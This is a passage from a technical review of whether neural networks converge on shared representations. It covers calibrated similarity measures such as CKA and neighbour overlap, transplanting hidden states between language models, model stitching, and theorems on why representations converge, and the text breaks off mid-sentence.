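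Computing RSA separately within each category tests whether models agree on, for example, what makes one dog look different from another. When Koepke and colleagues did this, an image model and a language model reached 77–85% of the agreement between image models, which is more than we would expect if the models agreed only on categories. The RSA score for all pictures may be lower because it depends almost entirely on pairs from different categories, including many pairs of unrelated things. When Koepke and colleagues averaged the pictures in each category first, the score was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models. The models thus agree fairly well on how categories relate and, given detailed captions, on how pictures within a category relate. They agree least on how individual pictures relate across the whole collection.

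Longer captions increased the agreement between image and language models only up to about 100–250 words. Beyond that length, agreement remained well below that between models of the same kind, so missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap.

### How much similarity chance produces

These comparisons assume that unrelated models would score close to zero. This is nearly true for neighbour overlap, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA can be high even between unrelated models, and that the problem gets worse as the models get larger.

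The first cause is *width*, the number of units in a layer. Take two unrelated networks with d units each, and suppose that all the units vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance between a unit in one network and a unit in the other should be 0. With only n inputs it will be slightly off, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). CKA adds up these squares for all d² pairs of units and divides by a quantity that is about d when n is much larger than d. The score that chance produces is therefore about

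$$\frac{d^2/(n-1)}{d} \approx \frac{d}{n}.$$

With 100 units (d) and 1,000 inputs (n), the approximation d/n gives a score of 0.1. The approximation fails when there are more units than inputs, because CKA can't exceed 1, but the score keeps rising towards 1. In a very wide layer, random representations are nearly at right angles to each other, so each network's similarity table shows every input as similar only to itself, and the two tables look alike. In the experiment with 1,024 pictures, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8.

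For neighbour overlap, chance gives k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 here, whatever the width.

The second cause is *depth*, the number of layers. Keeping the highest score among all pairs of layers favours deeper models, which have more pairs to choose from. If one model has 24 layers and the other 32, there are 768 pairs. Suppose pairs of unrelated layers score 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the pairs were independent, the highest of the 768 scores would be about 0.16. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with the number of layers. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so their CKA scores would rise with size even if their representations were unrelated.

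### Calibrating a score

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues compare the real score with shuffled ones, as Mahner and colleagues did for their dimensions, but repeat the search over layers in each shuffle:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers, and record the highest, *s*.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one. Use the same shuffle for every layer of the language model.
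3. Compute the score for every pair of layers again, and record the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 200.
5. Sort all 201 scores, including the real one, from low to high, and use the 191st as the threshold *a*. As before, report (*s* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), or 0 if that is negative.

The threshold therefore accounts for how much searching over many pairs of layers raises the highest score. Correcting each pair separately and then taking the highest score would still favour deeper models, which have more pairs to search.

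Calibration can turn a rising trend into a falling one. Suppose a small language model has a CKA of 0.30 with an image model and a threshold of 0.15, while a large one has a CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30. The raw score rises with model size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.18 to 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions as the original study. The correlation between CKA and the quality of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Other measures that depend on all distances also lost their trends, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that compares only close inputs showed no agreement after calibration, so the models seemed to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

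From this, Gröger and colleagues proposed that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. They call this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, after Plato's student, and present it as a weaker version of the original hypothesis, because two models that agreed on everything would also agree on neighbours. They do not claim to have shown that other kinds of agreement are absent, and a correlation of 0.45 is well above zero.

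Koepke and colleagues object to the word "local". Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are about 1% of the collection, which is the scale at which agreement holds up in collections of any size. They think the neighbourhoods that survived calibration are only further evidence of agreement on broad categories.

### Which layer sets the threshold

Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself can remove a real trend in CKA. The chance score differs between layers. For two layers it is

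$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}{n-1},$$

where r_A and r_B are the effective numbers of dimensions in the two layers. A layer whose variance is spread equally over 50 directions has an r of 50, however many units it has. When the highest score is taken within each shuffle, the threshold ends up near the largest chance score of any pair of layers, and this may not be the pair with the best real match.

Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.40 and a chance score of 0.10, and another pair has a CKA of 0.32 and a chance score of 0.30. The highest real score, 0.40, comes from the first pair, but the threshold, about 0.30, comes from the second. The calibrated score is therefore (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or 0.14. The first pair alone would give (0.40 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.33. If the effective dimension of some layer grows quickly with model size, the threshold can rise faster than the highest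 real score.

Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models, before and after this calibration:

| Family | Parameters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

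In the first three families, the largest chance score grew at least as fast as the raw CKA. In Pythia, the raw CKA grew faster, and the trend remained after calibration. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers (either the middle or the last), calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that it is an open question whether models converge on more than neighbourhoods.

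One of their results fits this explanation poorly. They predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would survive if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the highest score, but it still reversed. They also had only three model sizes each for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

The most worrying result is that measured agreement can rise or fall with model size depending on whether extreme activations are cut off, a step that gets little attention. In the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, Shi and colleagues found that CKA and neighbour overlap rose with model size when they cut off extreme activations, as Huh and colleagues had done (correlations of 0.70 and 0.84), but fell when they did not (−1.00 and −0.92). This is one model family at one depth, but it also affects neighbour overlap, the measure whose trend had remained after calibration.

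### Trees and distances

You and colleagues have a different objection to the idea that only neighbourhoods converge. CKA differs from neighbour overlap in two ways, because it covers the whole collection and also depends on distances. A difference between the two measures could come from either. You and colleagues therefore used a measure for each combination:

| | Which inputs are related | Whether their distances also match |
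|---|---|---|
| Near each input | Neighbour overlap | Neighbour overlap, weighted by distance |
| Across the collection | Spanning-tree overlap | Spanning-tree overlap, weighted by distance |

A *minimum spanning tree* connects all the inputs using links with the smallest possible total length. It has one link fewer than there are inputs. The five objects from the first section show how it differs from a list of neighbours. In network A, their activations were 0 for the cat, 1 for the dog, 4 for the apple, 9 for the car and 10 for the lorry. The tree links cat to dog, dog to apple, apple to car, and car to lorry. In network B, the apple is at 6, but the two trees share all their links, so the tree overlap is 1, although the neighbour overlap was 0.8.

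You and colleagues calibrated both kinds of overlap for the same 204 pairs of models. All pairs scored above chance on both measures, and both scores generally rose with model size. They conclude from this that the models also come to share structure across the whole collection.

To include distances, they kept the shared neighbours or links and gave each one a weight,

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

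where D_A and D_B are the two models' distances, each scaled by that model's own typical large distance. The number τ sets how strict the comparison is. The next table shows the weight of a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other, and how much of the original agreement was left on average.

| τ | Weight of a 10% mismatch | Left of neighbour agreement | Left of tree agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
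| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter comparison must lower the scores, so the drop alone is weak evidence. More importantly, the increase in scores with model size also flattened, both for neighbours and for trees. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, closely or distantly, but much less on the distances between them.

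The scores in the table suggest that the distances to shared neighbours still roughly match, typically differing by about 10 or 15%. Even at τ = 0.0001, about 90% of model pairs scored above chance for neighbours and 40% for trees.

The evidence from trees is weaker than it looks because, as Shi and colleagues point out, every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour. If a tree lacked such a link, we could shorten the tree by adding the link and removing a longer one from the path that had joined the two inputs. In network A, three of the four links join an object to its nearest neighbour, all except the link from apple to car. Two models that share many nearest neighbours must therefore share many links, even if the rest of their trees differ.

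In Shi and colleagues' own comparison of image and language models, links to nearest neighbours made up about 88% of the shared links, only slightly more than their 84–85% share of each tree. Only the remaining links could show agreement across the whole collection. In at least 93% of the pairs of models, the trees shared more of these links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of these shared links rose with model size. The tree results therefore support some shared structure beyond nearest neighbours, but they don't show that models converge on it.

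Image and language models disagree on which distances are larger, as well as on how large they are. Two models could share neighbours and trees but differ in distances if one merely stretched the other's distances without changing their order. For example, one model's distances might be the squares of the other's. Shi and colleagues tested this by finding the increasing curve that best turned one model's squared distances into the other's. The curve explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight line did.

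### What the evidence supports

Most of these results are compatible because the studies tested for different strengths of agreement. In Shi and colleagues' ordering, two models that agree on all distances also agree on the order of the distances, and two models that agree on the order also agree on every input's neighbours and on the spanning tree. The weaker kinds of agreement don't imply the stronger ones. Shi and colleagues place the Platonic Representation Hypothesis at the strong end, since it implies agreement on all distances, and neighbour overlap near the weak end.

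The best-supported claim is that image models and language models agree, far beyond chance, on which things broadly belong together. This holds after calibration and in collections of up to 15 million items, as long as each item's neighbourhood is about 1% of the collection. It confirms the weak form of the claim this report examines, for models trained on different kinds of input. Up to about 2024, better language models also agreed more with image models at this scale, but the trend has since weakened and may depend on how researchers treat extreme activations.

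Beyond broad groups, image and language models agree only partly. They share far fewer close neighbours than two image models do, and their distances match only roughly. Whether they become more alike in these respects as they grow is unknown, because the result depends on the layers compared and the calibration method. None of the five studies proves or rules out that networks are approaching a single model of reality.

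The shared groupings are of limited use for interpretability. If an image model puts violins near cellos, we can expect a language model to do the same, but we can't expect a given violin to have the same nearest match in both. Even if the two models share few nearest neighbours, labels for directions in one might still transfer to the other, because a linear map can relate two representations while changing which inputs are neighbours.

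## Swapping a hidden state from one language model into another

Similarity scores compare what two networks compute, but they don't show whether either network could use the other's representation. A direct test is to insert a representation from one network into another partway through a computation and check whether the second network's output changes as it should. *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on language models that different companies had trained separately.

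### France in place of Germany

Given the prompt "The capital of Germany is", a language model continues with "Berlin". On a common account of how this works, the early and middle layers build up a description of the subject at its last token, here "Germany". Later layers use that description to look up the answer in the model's weights. Cheng and colleagues call the description the *key* and the answer the *value*. They swapped the key:

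1. Run one model, the *donor*, on a prompt about France, and record its hidden state at "France" (the list of activations at that token) in one chosen layer.
2. Rotate and scale this state to fit the other model, the *recipient*.
3. Run the recipient on "The capital of Germany is". In one chosen layer, replace its state at "Germany" with the converted state.
4. Let the recipient's remaining layers run as usual.

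The transfer succeeds if the recipient generates "Paris". The recipient's weights and prompt text stay the same, so the prompt still mentions Germany.

### Solving for the rotation

To find the right rotation, Cheng and colleagues collected keys for the same facts from both models. Let μ_A and μ_B be the average keys of the donor and the recipient, and let Z_A and Z_B hold the keys minus those averages, with one key per column. A donor key z_A becomes

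$$\hat z_B = \mu_B + sR\,(z_A - \mu_A), \qquad R = UV^\top, \qquad s = \frac{\|Z_B\|}{\|Z_A\|},$$

where U and V come from the singular value decomposition Z_B Z_Aᵀ = UΣVᵀ. This decomposition splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along each axis (Σ) and another rotation. The formula for R drops the stretch and keeps the two rotations. The scale s gives the converted keys the same overall spread as the recipient's own.

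This R solves the orthogonal Procrustes problem from the first section. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so the rotated donor keys are closest to the recipient's keys when the sum of their dot products is largest. That sum equals σ₁t₁ + σ₂t₂ + …, where the σ's are the stretches in Σ and the t's are the diagonal entries of VᵀRᵀU. This product is itself a rotation matrix, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when all the t's equal 1, which happens when R = UVᵀ.

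Here is an invented example with two units per model and four countries:

| Country | Donor key | Minus average (1, 1) | Recipient key | Minus average (5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | (11, 10) | (6, 8) |
| Japan | (−1, 1) | (−2, 0) | (−1, −6) | (−6, −8) |
| Italy | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (1, 5) | (−4, 3) |
| Egypt | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (9, −1) | (4, −3) |

Multiplying out the centred keys gives

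$$Z_B Z_A^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 24 & -8 \\ 32 & 6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 40 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two columns on the left are at right angles and have lengths 40 and 10, so V is the identity matrix and dividing each column by its length gives R, a rotation of about 53 degrees. The scale is √250/√10 = 5.

France was not among the four countries. If the donor's key for France is (2, 2), subtracting the average gives (1, 1), rotating gives (−0.2, 1.4), scaling gives (−1, 7), and adding the recipient's average gives (4, 9). This state would replace the recipient's state at "Germany".

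In the example, one rotation fits all four countries exactly, which never happens with real keys. Real rotations are also much more complicated than the formula makes them look. For a layer with 4,096 units, a rotation has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers. Cheng and colleagues fitted each rotation on fewer than 5,000 facts, so only its performance on new subjects counts as evidence.

### Twelve models and 8,800 facts

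The 12 models came from eight families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, and had between 1.5 and 27 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues tested 20 pairs on 8,800 facts covering 16 relations, such as a country's capital or a book's author. For each pair, they kept only the facts that both models could recall. They divided the facts by subject, so no subject used to fit the rotation appeared in the test. They used a separate validation set to choose which layers to swap.

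The rotated key made the recipient give the donor's answer in a median of 41% of cases across pairs (range 34–46%). Controls, including random rotations and rotations fitted to shuffled facts, did so in at most 2.2% of cases.

Even a perfect conversion would probably not reach 100%. When Cheng and colleagues inserted the recipient's own key for France, the median was only 55%. One likely reason is that the swap changes a single state, and other parts of the computation may already contain information about Germany. The rotated key did 60% to 93% as well as the recipient's own key, depending on the pair. Swaps between models from different families worked nearly as well (40% on average) as swaps within a family (42%), so shared design and training data within a family don't explain the result.

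Cheng and colleagues also tried other ways of converting the keys:

| Map | Pairs where it beat the rotation | No significant difference | Pairs where it did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Rotation after equalising the variance in all directions | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Ridge regression | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Small trained network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Rotation with the least-squares scale | 0 | 7 | 13 |

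(Ridge regression fits an unrestricted linear map with a penalty on large weights.)

More flexible maps thus rarely do better, but this doesn't show that the true relationship is a rotation. Ordinary regression seems to lose mainly because its outputs are too small. When a fit is imperfect, least squares shrinks every prediction towards the average. For example, if the rotated donor keys and the recipient's keys have an overall correlation of 0.7, the least-squares scale is 0.7 times s, and the converted keys are 30% closer to the average than they should be. The last row shows that this shrinkage alone harms the rotation. When Cheng and colleagues rescaled the ridge regression, it did about as well as the rotation.

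Two further results suggest that the models share a common structure, rather than each pair being related in its own way. Converting a key from model A to B and then from B to C was a median of 99% as accurate as converting it directly from A to C. If each conversion lost different information, two in a row should have done noticeably worse than one. And when Cheng and colleagues kept only the 256 directions with the most variance in each model, the rotation retained a median of 74% of its accuracy. Much of the information the recipient model uses is therefore in a small part of the state.

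Cheng and colleagues also tested a rotated key on what they call *dark memories*, facts that the recipient stores but fails to recall. The key recovered 18% of them, while controls recovered at most 1.1%, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026). Cheng and colleagues suggest that recall can fail because the key is poor, even though the knowledge is in the weights. This explanation requires the donor's state to identify the subject without containing the answer. Otherwise, the recovered fact might have come from the donor.

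These results cover only one task, recalling single facts, and one position in the text, the last token of the subject. Choosing the layers on validation facts and reporting results on test facts avoids the inflated scores that searching over layers caused in comparisons of image and text models. But the results are for the best pair of layers, and other layers may convert less well. Most swaps also failed, even when both models could recall the facts.

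### The same test across languages

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, found similar results with models that had even less in common. Each of their main models had 125 million parameters and was trained on text in only one language. They fitted rotations on about 4,000 sentences and their translations. On new sentences, the rotated representation was closest to that of the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 81% for an unrestricted linear map. The linear map had the smaller squared error, so the map with the lowest error isn't always the best at matching sentences to their translations.

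They then used the same rotations, without refitting, to move an English model's state for a country into models of five other languages. This made that country's capital more probable in 66–85% of cases, compared with 76–98% when they used the receiving model's own state and about 50% when they used random states. The rotations had been fitted on whole sentences, so they carried over to a new task and a new position in the text. Cheng and colleagues' design doesn't test this kind of transfer.

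The success rates aren't comparable with Cheng and colleagues' 41%, because Zhou and colleagues counted any increase in probability as a success, even from 1% to 2%. They also replaced the state in every layer from a starting point onwards, and for each language they picked a starting point that gave good results.

### Swaps that failed

Two other studies found that a good match between representations was not enough for a swap to work. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) fitted a linear map from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. The converted states had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the real ones, where 1 means the same direction. But when they replaced the larger model's states with converted ones, the share of outputs containing the correct answer fell from 8.8% to 0.3%.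 The converted states were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length raised the share to only 0.8%. Reinserting the larger model's own states by the same procedure did not lower the share.

A cosine of 0.97 may mostly reflect what all the states have in common. Suppose every state consists of a part of length 10 that is the same for all inputs and a part of length 2 that is specific to the input. Two states with unrelated specific parts then have a cosine of 100/104, or 0.96. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting the averages before fitting. Zhang and Xin also replaced the states for the whole prompt, whereas Cheng and colleagues replaced only one. Zhang and Xin's task required several steps of reasoning, which the larger model could rarely do even without the replacement.

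In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained small networks to convert states that represented whole questions from one model to another. For three pairs of models, the converted state identified the right question among 20 candidates 45–50% of the time. But inserting it during generation moved the output towards that question in only one pair, from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini (23% of trials, against none when the state came from a different question). It had no such effect in any trial of the two pairs that ended in Mistral-7B. With 30 trials per pair, a true success rate of up to about 10% could easily go unnoticed, so the results are only weak evidence that transfer into Mistral-7B is impossible, but better evidence that accurately matching a converted state to its question doesn't predict whether inserting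 it will affect the output.

The successful swaps moved the state for a single named thing at the point where the model was about to look up a fact about it. It is not yet clear how far the method extends beyond this case.

### Stitching networks together

Long before this, researchers had tested whether image networks could use each other's representations. In *model stitching*, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, the first layers of one network feed into the last layers of another through a simple connecting layer, the stitch. Researchers train only the stitch, so that the combined network classifies images well.

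Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, tested whether networks are like "snowflakes", each with internals incompatible with every other's, or fit the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks are alike, as happy families are in Tolstoy's opening line. Their results favoured the second. Stitching together networks that differed only in their random starting weights and training samples raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points. Stitching networks trained with labels to networks trained without them raised it by up to 5 points. A network trained on 10,000 images improved when its first layers were replaced with those of a network trained on 25,000. Stitching in an untrained network worked badly, particularly at later layers, so the stitch alone could not account for the good results with trained networks.

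A trained stitch can do more than translate between similar representations. *Model Stitching* (2023) reports that late layers of one network can often be stitched to much earlier layers of another, even though those layers should have different functions. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, then showed that stitching can succeed between networks that encode entirely different information.

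In one experiment, Smith and colleagues stitched a network trained to recognise plain coloured squares into one trained to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. They trained the stitch on coloured squares, with each colour assigned to a digit. The combined network was 100% accurate, although none of the pictures contained a digit, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task. They also replaced the first network with random noise, generating one cluster per class and stitching the clusters into a network trained on ImageNet. From the fourth of its five blocks onwards, the accuracy was 100%, compared with 76% for the original network on real photographs.

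This works because the stitch only has to send each cluster to a place that the second network assigns to the right class. If all red squares lie together, the stitch can send them to a place that the digit network classifies as a 0, regardless of what made them cluster. When Smith and colleagues spread the noise out so that the clusters were harder to separate, accuracy fell.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes this failure to the fact that standard stitching doesn't account for which input changes each network ignores. It proposes a stricter form that checks compatibility in both directions.

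### Does the objection apply to the rotation?

Smith and colleagues' objection applies only partly to Plato's Key. They trained their stitches on the correct labels, whereas the rotation in Plato's Key is fitted to reproduce the recipient's own keys, without using the recipient's answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) calls the first approach task loss matching and the second direct matching. Fitting to the keys rules out a map that merely finds some state, however unnatural, that triggers the right output.

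Restricting the map to a rotation offers limited protection against matching unrelated concepts. Ten random cluster centres in a space with thousands of dimensions are all about equally far apart, so a rotation can line up one set of ten with another in any order, including red with 0. Direct matching would also allow this if the researcher supplied those pairs.

The stronger safeguard is that the test subjects are new. In the experiment with coloured squares, the stitch was trained on examples of every colour. But the rotation was never fitted on France, so it can produce "Paris" only if France has a similar position relative to the training subjects in both models. Arbitrary pairings would not provide this similarity, and the rotations fitted to shuffled facts failed. The safeguard is weaker for relations in which many subjects share an answer, since a new subject might only need to land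 near training subjects with the same answer.

However, a correct answer doesn't show that the two states agree in every respect. The donor's state might also encode France's climate or its football team in a form the recipient can't read, and a question about the capital wouldn't reveal this. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) similarly points out that a successful stitching map can ignore much of the natural variation in the receiving network's states.

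### Translating embeddings and moving directions

All the maps so far required matched examples, such as the same fact in two models or a sentence and its translation. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) removed this requirement for text embeddings, which search engines use to summarise a whole text as a single list of numbers. Its system, vec2vec, learns to convert embeddings from different models into a common space and out again without being given two embeddings of the same text. For one pair of models, the correct embedding was the closest to the converted one, out of 8,192 texts, 99% of the time. A standard method that also works without pairs almost never found the right text, although its conversions had a cosine of 0.70 with the correct embeddings, compared with 0.80 for vec2vec. Here too, a fairly high cosine was weak evidence that a conversion was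 usable.

Such a system couldn't work if the two models arranged their embeddings in unrelated ways. The result is therefore strong evidence that models share an arrangement, at least models that produce embeddings. It doesn't show that one model can continue a computation from another's hidden state, because an embedding is a model's final output.

For interpretability, moving a direction is often more useful than moving a whole state. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's hidden states to push its output towards a concept such as happiness. A *probe* is a readout that measures a concept from those states. The rotation formula turns a steering vector d in the donor into sRd in the recipient. In the two-unit example, (1, 0) becomes (3, 4). A probe with weights v in the recipient becomes a probe on the donor with weights sRᵀv and an added constant that accounts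 for the averages.

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) used a linear map to move steering vectors between language models, and found that vectors from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters could steer one with 7 billion. This is an easier test than replacing a state, because the vector is only added to the recipient's own state. Zhang and Xin likewise found that adding a small amount of the converted state did no measurable harm, though it did not help either. They also cite work by Chen and colleagues that transferred sparse autoencoder latents between language models of different sizes.

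### Has the Platonic hypothesis been validated?

Two days after *Plato's Key* appeared, Andrew Trask, a researcher who works on AI and privacy, argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (2026) that it had confirmed the hypothesis. He concludes that separately trained networks converge on "the same neurons", suggests that 99.99% of training may rediscover what earlier models already contain, and calls interpretability "probably solvable". Most of these conclusions are conditional on the hypothesis being true, although he states this as fact in the title.

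The experiment doesn't support the claim that the models have the same neurons. If they did, but in a different order, a permutation would be enough to convert the keys, whereas a rotation generally mixes all the neurons. In the two-unit example, the recipient's first unit is 0.6 times the donor's first unit minus 0.8 times its second, so no unit in one model matches a unit in the other. Most neurons in the Pythia models had no match even in a model of the same design from another training run.

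The experiment also doesn't measure how much knowledge two models share, because Cheng and colleagues kept only facts that both models could recall. Their results therefore provide no basis for the 99.99% figure.

All 12 models were language models, though the hypothesis also covers image models. The hypothesis predicts that transfer accuracy rises with model size, but it did not clearly do so here. The three pairs that include the largest model averaged 40%, the same as the three that include the smallest. This is not evidence against the hypothesis either, because there were so few pairs and no attempt to vary size alone.

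The experiment supports the middle form of the claim, for one part of what language models do. A map fitted on some subjects also works on others, and the recipient model can use the result. That should let interpreters reuse labels for directions in these keys, but somebody still has to find the labels. Cheng and colleagues moved the whole state at "France" without having to identify which of its features mean "country", "European" or "France", which counts against Trask's argument that we must know where concepts are if we can transplant them.

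## Why convergence should happen, and what the proofs assume

A rotation can transfer a fact from one language model to another, but that experiment doesn't explain why models from different companies represent facts so similarly. There may be only a few good ways to represent the world, the training method may have a single best solution, or the models may share too much of their design and data to learn very different representations. Researchers have proved versions of the first two explanations, under assumptions that real training rarely meets.

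### Three pressures

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why networks should learn more similar representations as they grow. The first is the number of tasks. A network that only has to tell dogs from cars can rely on fur, wheels or the colour of the background. If it must also tell dogs from wolves, name breeds and judge distances, far fewer representations will work. Predicting the next word of any text on the internet amounts to a very large number of tasks. The second reason is size. If a training objective has one best representation, large networks can get close to it, while small networks may be unable to compute it and will each differ from it in different ways. The third is simplicity. A large network could fit its data in its own needlessly complicated way, but training tends to favour simple functions, and Huh and colleagues suppose that this tendency grows stronger with size.

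These pressures can leave more than one solution. Networks trained to add modulo 113 all learned the task, but every frequency was equally good and equally simple, so different networks ended up using different ones. The argument from size also assumes that a single best representation exists, which is much of what needs to be shown.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) prove a precise version of the argument from many tasks in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*. A network receives noisy, possibly very distorted measurements of a few hidden quantities. It then answers yes-or-no questions, each about whether some weighted sum of the quantities exceeds a threshold. If its answers are the correct probabilities given the evidence, and there are at least as many independent questions as quantities, then the network's internal state must contain the best estimate of every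 quantity.

Suppose a fruit has two hidden quantities, ripeness r and size s, and the noise in the averaged measurements has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the network gives an 84% probability that r is above 0, its estimate of r must be one standard deviation above 0, which is 0.1. If it gives a 97.7% probability that 0.6r + 0.8s is above 0, its estimate of that sum must be two standard deviations above 0, which is 0.2, so s is 0.175. Anyone who knows the questions can therefore work out both quantities from the answers. The noise is essential because without it every answer would be 0% or 100%, regardless of the distance to the threshold.

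So two networks trained on entirely different questions must contain the same estimates, as long as each set of questions covers all the quantities. This is a strong reason to expect shared features. But the theorem doesn't limit what else the networks may store. It guarantees that the quantities lie along perpendicular directions only when the questions far outnumber the quantities. It also assumes a fixed list of quantities that every question depends on, and nobody has such a list for photographs or text.

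### Similarity as co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealised world. This world is a sequence of events, each with exactly one picture and one caption. In a form of contrastive training, a network receives pairs of pictures. Half of the pairs come from moments close together in time and half from random moments, and the network has to tell which kind each pair is. It turns each picture into a list of numbers and bases its answer on the dot product of the two lists.

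In the invented example below, 20% of events are dogs, 20% are leashes and 60% are cars. The second column gives the share of nearby pairs that consist of the row's two events in that order.

| Pair | Share of nearby pairs | Share expected by chance | Ratio | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, leash | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| dog, car | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| leash, car | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
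| dog, dog | 0.08 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.69 |
| leash, leash | 0.08 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.69 |
| car, car | 0.48 | 0.36 | 1.33 | 0.29 |

Dogs appear near cars as often as near leashes. But cars are three times as common as leashes, so dogs appear near cars less often than chance would predict, and near leashes more often. Given a dog and a leash, the best answer is that the odds are 1.5 to 1 in favour of a nearby pair. The network gives the best answers overall if its dot products equal the logarithms of these odds,

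$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

up to a constant that is the same for every pair. This quantity is called *pointwise mutual information*.

A second network trained in the same way on captions should arrive at the same dot products, because every caption stands for exactly one event and so all the shares in the table stay the same. If the constants also match, the two representations differ only by a rotation, because the dot products determine the lists of numbers up to a rotation.

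The proof assumes that events, pictures and captions match one to one. Huh and colleagues point out that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that in such cases two models will agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share. The proof also requires events to occur near other instances of themselves often enough, since otherwise no lists of numbers have the required dot products. It covers only contrastive training, whereas most language models learn by predicting the next word.

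### A theorem for separately trained encoders

In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun announced that they had turned the Platonic Representation Hypothesis into a theorem. Their paper, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, studies joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). In a JEPA, a network called an encoder turns each input into a list of numbers. It is trained to produce similar lists for *positive pairs*, which are pairs of inputs that the researcher has declared to be related. The encoder could do this trivially by giving every input the same list, so the training objective includes a term that forces the lists to spread out.

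The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states. Photographs and captions each depict every state, and neither ever depicts two different states identically. A photograph encoder and a caption encoder then agree up to a rotation if their positive pairs relate the same states equally often, and if the best solution to the training problem is unique up to rotation. The proof is short:

1. Each photograph identifies its state, so a photograph encoder amounts to a function h that assigns a list of numbers to each state. The same holds for a caption encoder.
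2. The training loss depends only on the lists given to paired states and on how all the lists are spread out. The pairs relate the same states in both cases, so both encoders minimise the same loss L(h).
3. By assumption, every solution is a rotation of a single function h\*. One encoder therefore computes Q₁h\* and the other Q₂h\*, and the rotation Q₁Q₂ᵀ converts the second into the first.

Most of the difficulty lies in the assumption of uniqueness. Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness for encoders whose loss is the squared distance between paired lists and whose units are *whitened*, meaning that each has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated. The pairs must also meet a condition, illustrated here by a world with four equally common states: a dog on a beach, a dog in a park, a car on a street and a car in a garage. Given one half of a positive pair, the other half shows the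 same state with probability 0.5, the other state with the same object with probability 0.3, and each remaining state with probability 0.1.

An encoder with one unit could assign +1 to both dogs and −1 to both cars. Only pairs that mix a dog with a car would then add to the loss. Each adds 4, and they make up 20% of pairs, so the loss would be 0.8. If the encoder instead assigned +1 to the beach and the street and −1 to the park and the garage, the loss would be 1.6. Separating dogs from cars is the best solution, and the only one apart from reversing the signs. With two units, the solution is no longer unique, because the second unit could separate either the two dog scenes or the two car scenes with the same loss.

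In general, let p(z) be the probability of a state and π(z, z′) the probability of a pair, and let K be the matrix with entries π(z, z′)/√(p(z)p(z′)). Its eigenvalues 1 = μ₀ ≥ μ₁ ≥ μ₂ … measure how well the pairs preserve different properties of the states. An encoder with k units stores the k best-preserved properties, with a loss of

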